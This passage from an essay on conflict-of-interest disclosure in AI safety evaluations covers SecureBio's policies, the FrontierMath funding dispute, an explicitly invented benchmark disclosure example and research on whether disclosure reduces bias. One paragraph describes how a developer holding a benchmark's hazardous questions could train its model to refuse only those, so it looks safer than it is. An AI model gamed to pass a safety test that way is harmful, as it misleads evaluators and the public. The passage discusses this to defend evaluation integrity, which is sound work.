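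SecureBio comes close to that. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information. SecureBio then discloses whether any cuts materially affect its conclusions, though outsiders have to trust its judgement on this. It decides which biological details are too dangerous to publish by comparing them with the material in its BioTIER benchmark that models should refuse, or by consulting academics, governments and civil society groups. It also publishes corrections.

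STREAM recommends that developers show any sensitive details they withhold to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report. This would be more convincing than the developer's own assurance. The Canadian AI Safety Institute similarly suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to developers who need to fix a problem.

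STREAM's checklist also includes notable disagreements about what the results mean. If OpenAI and SecureBio still disagreed about GPT-5.5's safeguards when OpenAI published its report, STREAM would have called for the report to say so. Readers would have learned more about SecureBio's independence from that disclosure than from knowing that OpenAI had paid for the assessment.

### What late disclosure cost FrontierMath

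The best-known failure to disclose funding for an AI benchmark involved a mathematics test. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute, released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems written by professional mathematicians. The original paper didn't mention that OpenAI had funded the work. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with under 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support in a new version of the paper at about the same time.

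In January 2025, people on the online forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding some problems for an independent check.

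When Epoch tested the publicly released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The released model differed from the one announced in December, and OpenAI may have used more computing power or a different selection of problems in its own test, so the score isn't good evidence that OpenAI had cheated. But people who had just learned about the funding had an obvious reason to suspect cheating.

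Because Epoch stayed silent, its honest result looked much like a dishonest one. The mathematicians also lost the chance to refuse to write problems for an AI company or to ask for more money, as some might have done. A one-sentence disclosure in the November paper would have prevented most of this, but Epoch could have included it only if it had refused the confidentiality clause. An evaluator therefore needs to settle the right to disclose before it signs a contract, and should turn the work down if the developer won't agree.

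The same secrecy would be more dangerous in biology. A developer that has a benchmark's hazardous questions could train its model to refuse only those, which would make the model look safer than it is. SecureBio guards against this by banning developers from training on its tests, withholding answers, reporting only overall scores, and keeping some questions entirely private. If a model did much worse on the private questions than on the others, SecureBio would have reason to suspect that the test had leaked.

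### A disclosure for an invented benchmark

Suppose that the Marlow Institute, an invented non-profit, builds a biology benchmark and uses it to test a model from an invented company called Larch AI. A full disclosure might contain these seven lines:

1. Larch AI paid the institute $400,000 to write the questions and run the test. The payment did not depend on the result.
2. The Larch Foundation, which owns shares in Larch AI, gave the institute $3 million last year for unrelated research on air filters.
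3. One author owns Larch AI shares worth about $30,000.
4. Another author left a job at Larch AI ten months ago, and a third will start work there in March.
5. Larch AI gave the authors nine days with an unreleased version of the model without safeguards, and $60,000 in free computing.
6. Larch AI has seen 70% of the questions but none of the answers. It has not seen the other 30%.
7. Larch AI read a draft and could request the removal of confidential information. The authors made two cuts at its request, and neither affects the conclusions.

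The table shows how the rules would apply if the institute published in a journal that uses the ICMJE form, presented the work at NeurIPS, or adopted one of the voluntary standards. AEF-1 would probably cover much the same lines as SecureBio's policy, which was developed partly to follow that standard.

| Line | Clearly required by | Probably covered or recommended by |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Payment for the study | ICMJE, NeurIPS, SecureBio | Canadian guidance |
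| 2. Grant from the foundation | None | ICMJE, NeurIPS, SecureBio |
| 3. Shares | ICMJE, NeurIPS | SecureBio, Canadian guidance |
| 4. Past and future jobs | None | ICMJE, NeurIPS and SecureBio, with the future job less certain |
| 5. Access and free computing | ICMJE for free materials, SecureBio for model access | NeurIPS for computing, STREAM and Canadian guidance for the model version |
| 6. Who has seen the questions | SecureBio | Canadian guidance |
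| 7. Review and cuts | ICMJE for restrictions on publication, SecureBio for the effect of cuts | None |

If the authors posted the paper only on arXiv, they wouldn't have to include any of the seven lines. If they followed only STREAM, they would describe the model version and safeguards in detail but could leave out every payment.

Apollo's rules would change the project more than they would change the disclosure. The author with shares couldn't take part in the test. The institute would also have to refuse the $3 million if it treated Larch AI and its foundation as one organisation. Apollo's four published rules don't include a promise to disclose payment in every report, so the first line of the disclosure might still be missing. Combining Apollo's restrictions with SecureBio's disclosures would be better than using either alone.

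Most of these rules don't require dollar amounts. The ICMJE form has no separate box for sums, and SecureBio promises to disclose funding but doesn't promise to say how much. Yet $400,000 would matter much more to an institute with a budget of $800,000 than to one with a budget of $80 million. Authors should give the payment as a share of annual revenue, at least when that share exceeds a few per cent.

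### Does disclosure reduce bias?

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested the effects of disclosing a conflict of interest in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. Other volunteers, who could examine the jar more closely, gave them advice. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. In one group, the guessers learned that their adviser gained from a high guess.

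Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when their incentive was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. The guessers discounted the advice after a disclosure, but not by enough. Their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18, and they earned less money than guessers who hadn't been told of the incentive.

Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they say. Or disclosing a conflict may make advisers feel entitled to give biased advice, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Similarly, a paid evaluator might think that a sentence about funding has dealt with the conflict and then take less care over the conclusions.

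The coin-jar experiment is a poor model of an AI evaluation in some ways. Its volunteers were strangers with little reputation to lose, while SecureBio and METR publish repeatedly for experts who can compare their work with other results. In a 2009 experiment by Bryan Church and Xi Kuang, disclosure reduced bias when people who received biased advice could pay to punish the adviser. Evaluators can lose clients, donors and public trust, so their position may be closer to that of the advisers in this second experiment, if someone can detect the bias.

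Disclosure can also pressure the person who receives it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after learning of a conflict but sometimes felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would imply they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure fell when people could decide in private or when the disclosure came from a third party. Officials who meet evaluators face to face might feel some of this pressure, but someone reading a report alone probably wouldn't.

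Experts don't always use disclosures well either. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 US doctors summaries of invented drug trials, randomly varying the funder and the quality of the methods. Doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when industry had funded the trial than when the government had, even if the trial was rigorous. This is reasonable if industry trials have hidden faults. But if readers of biosecurity research react the same way, a careful study funded by OpenAI could have less influence than a weak one funded by a foundation.

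In a randomised trial at a medical journal, Leslie John and colleagues (2019) found that reviewers who received the authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures rated the papers about the same as reviewers who didn't. The reviewers may have judged the methods on their merits, or they may not have known how to adjust for a conflict.

The most encouraging result is that having to disclose conflicts of interest can lead people to avoid them. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. More advisers turned it down when they knew they would have to disclose it, so that they could say they had nothing to declare. An evaluator offered a developer's grant has the same choice, so a disclosure rule could reduce conflicts even if most readers skip the funding statement.
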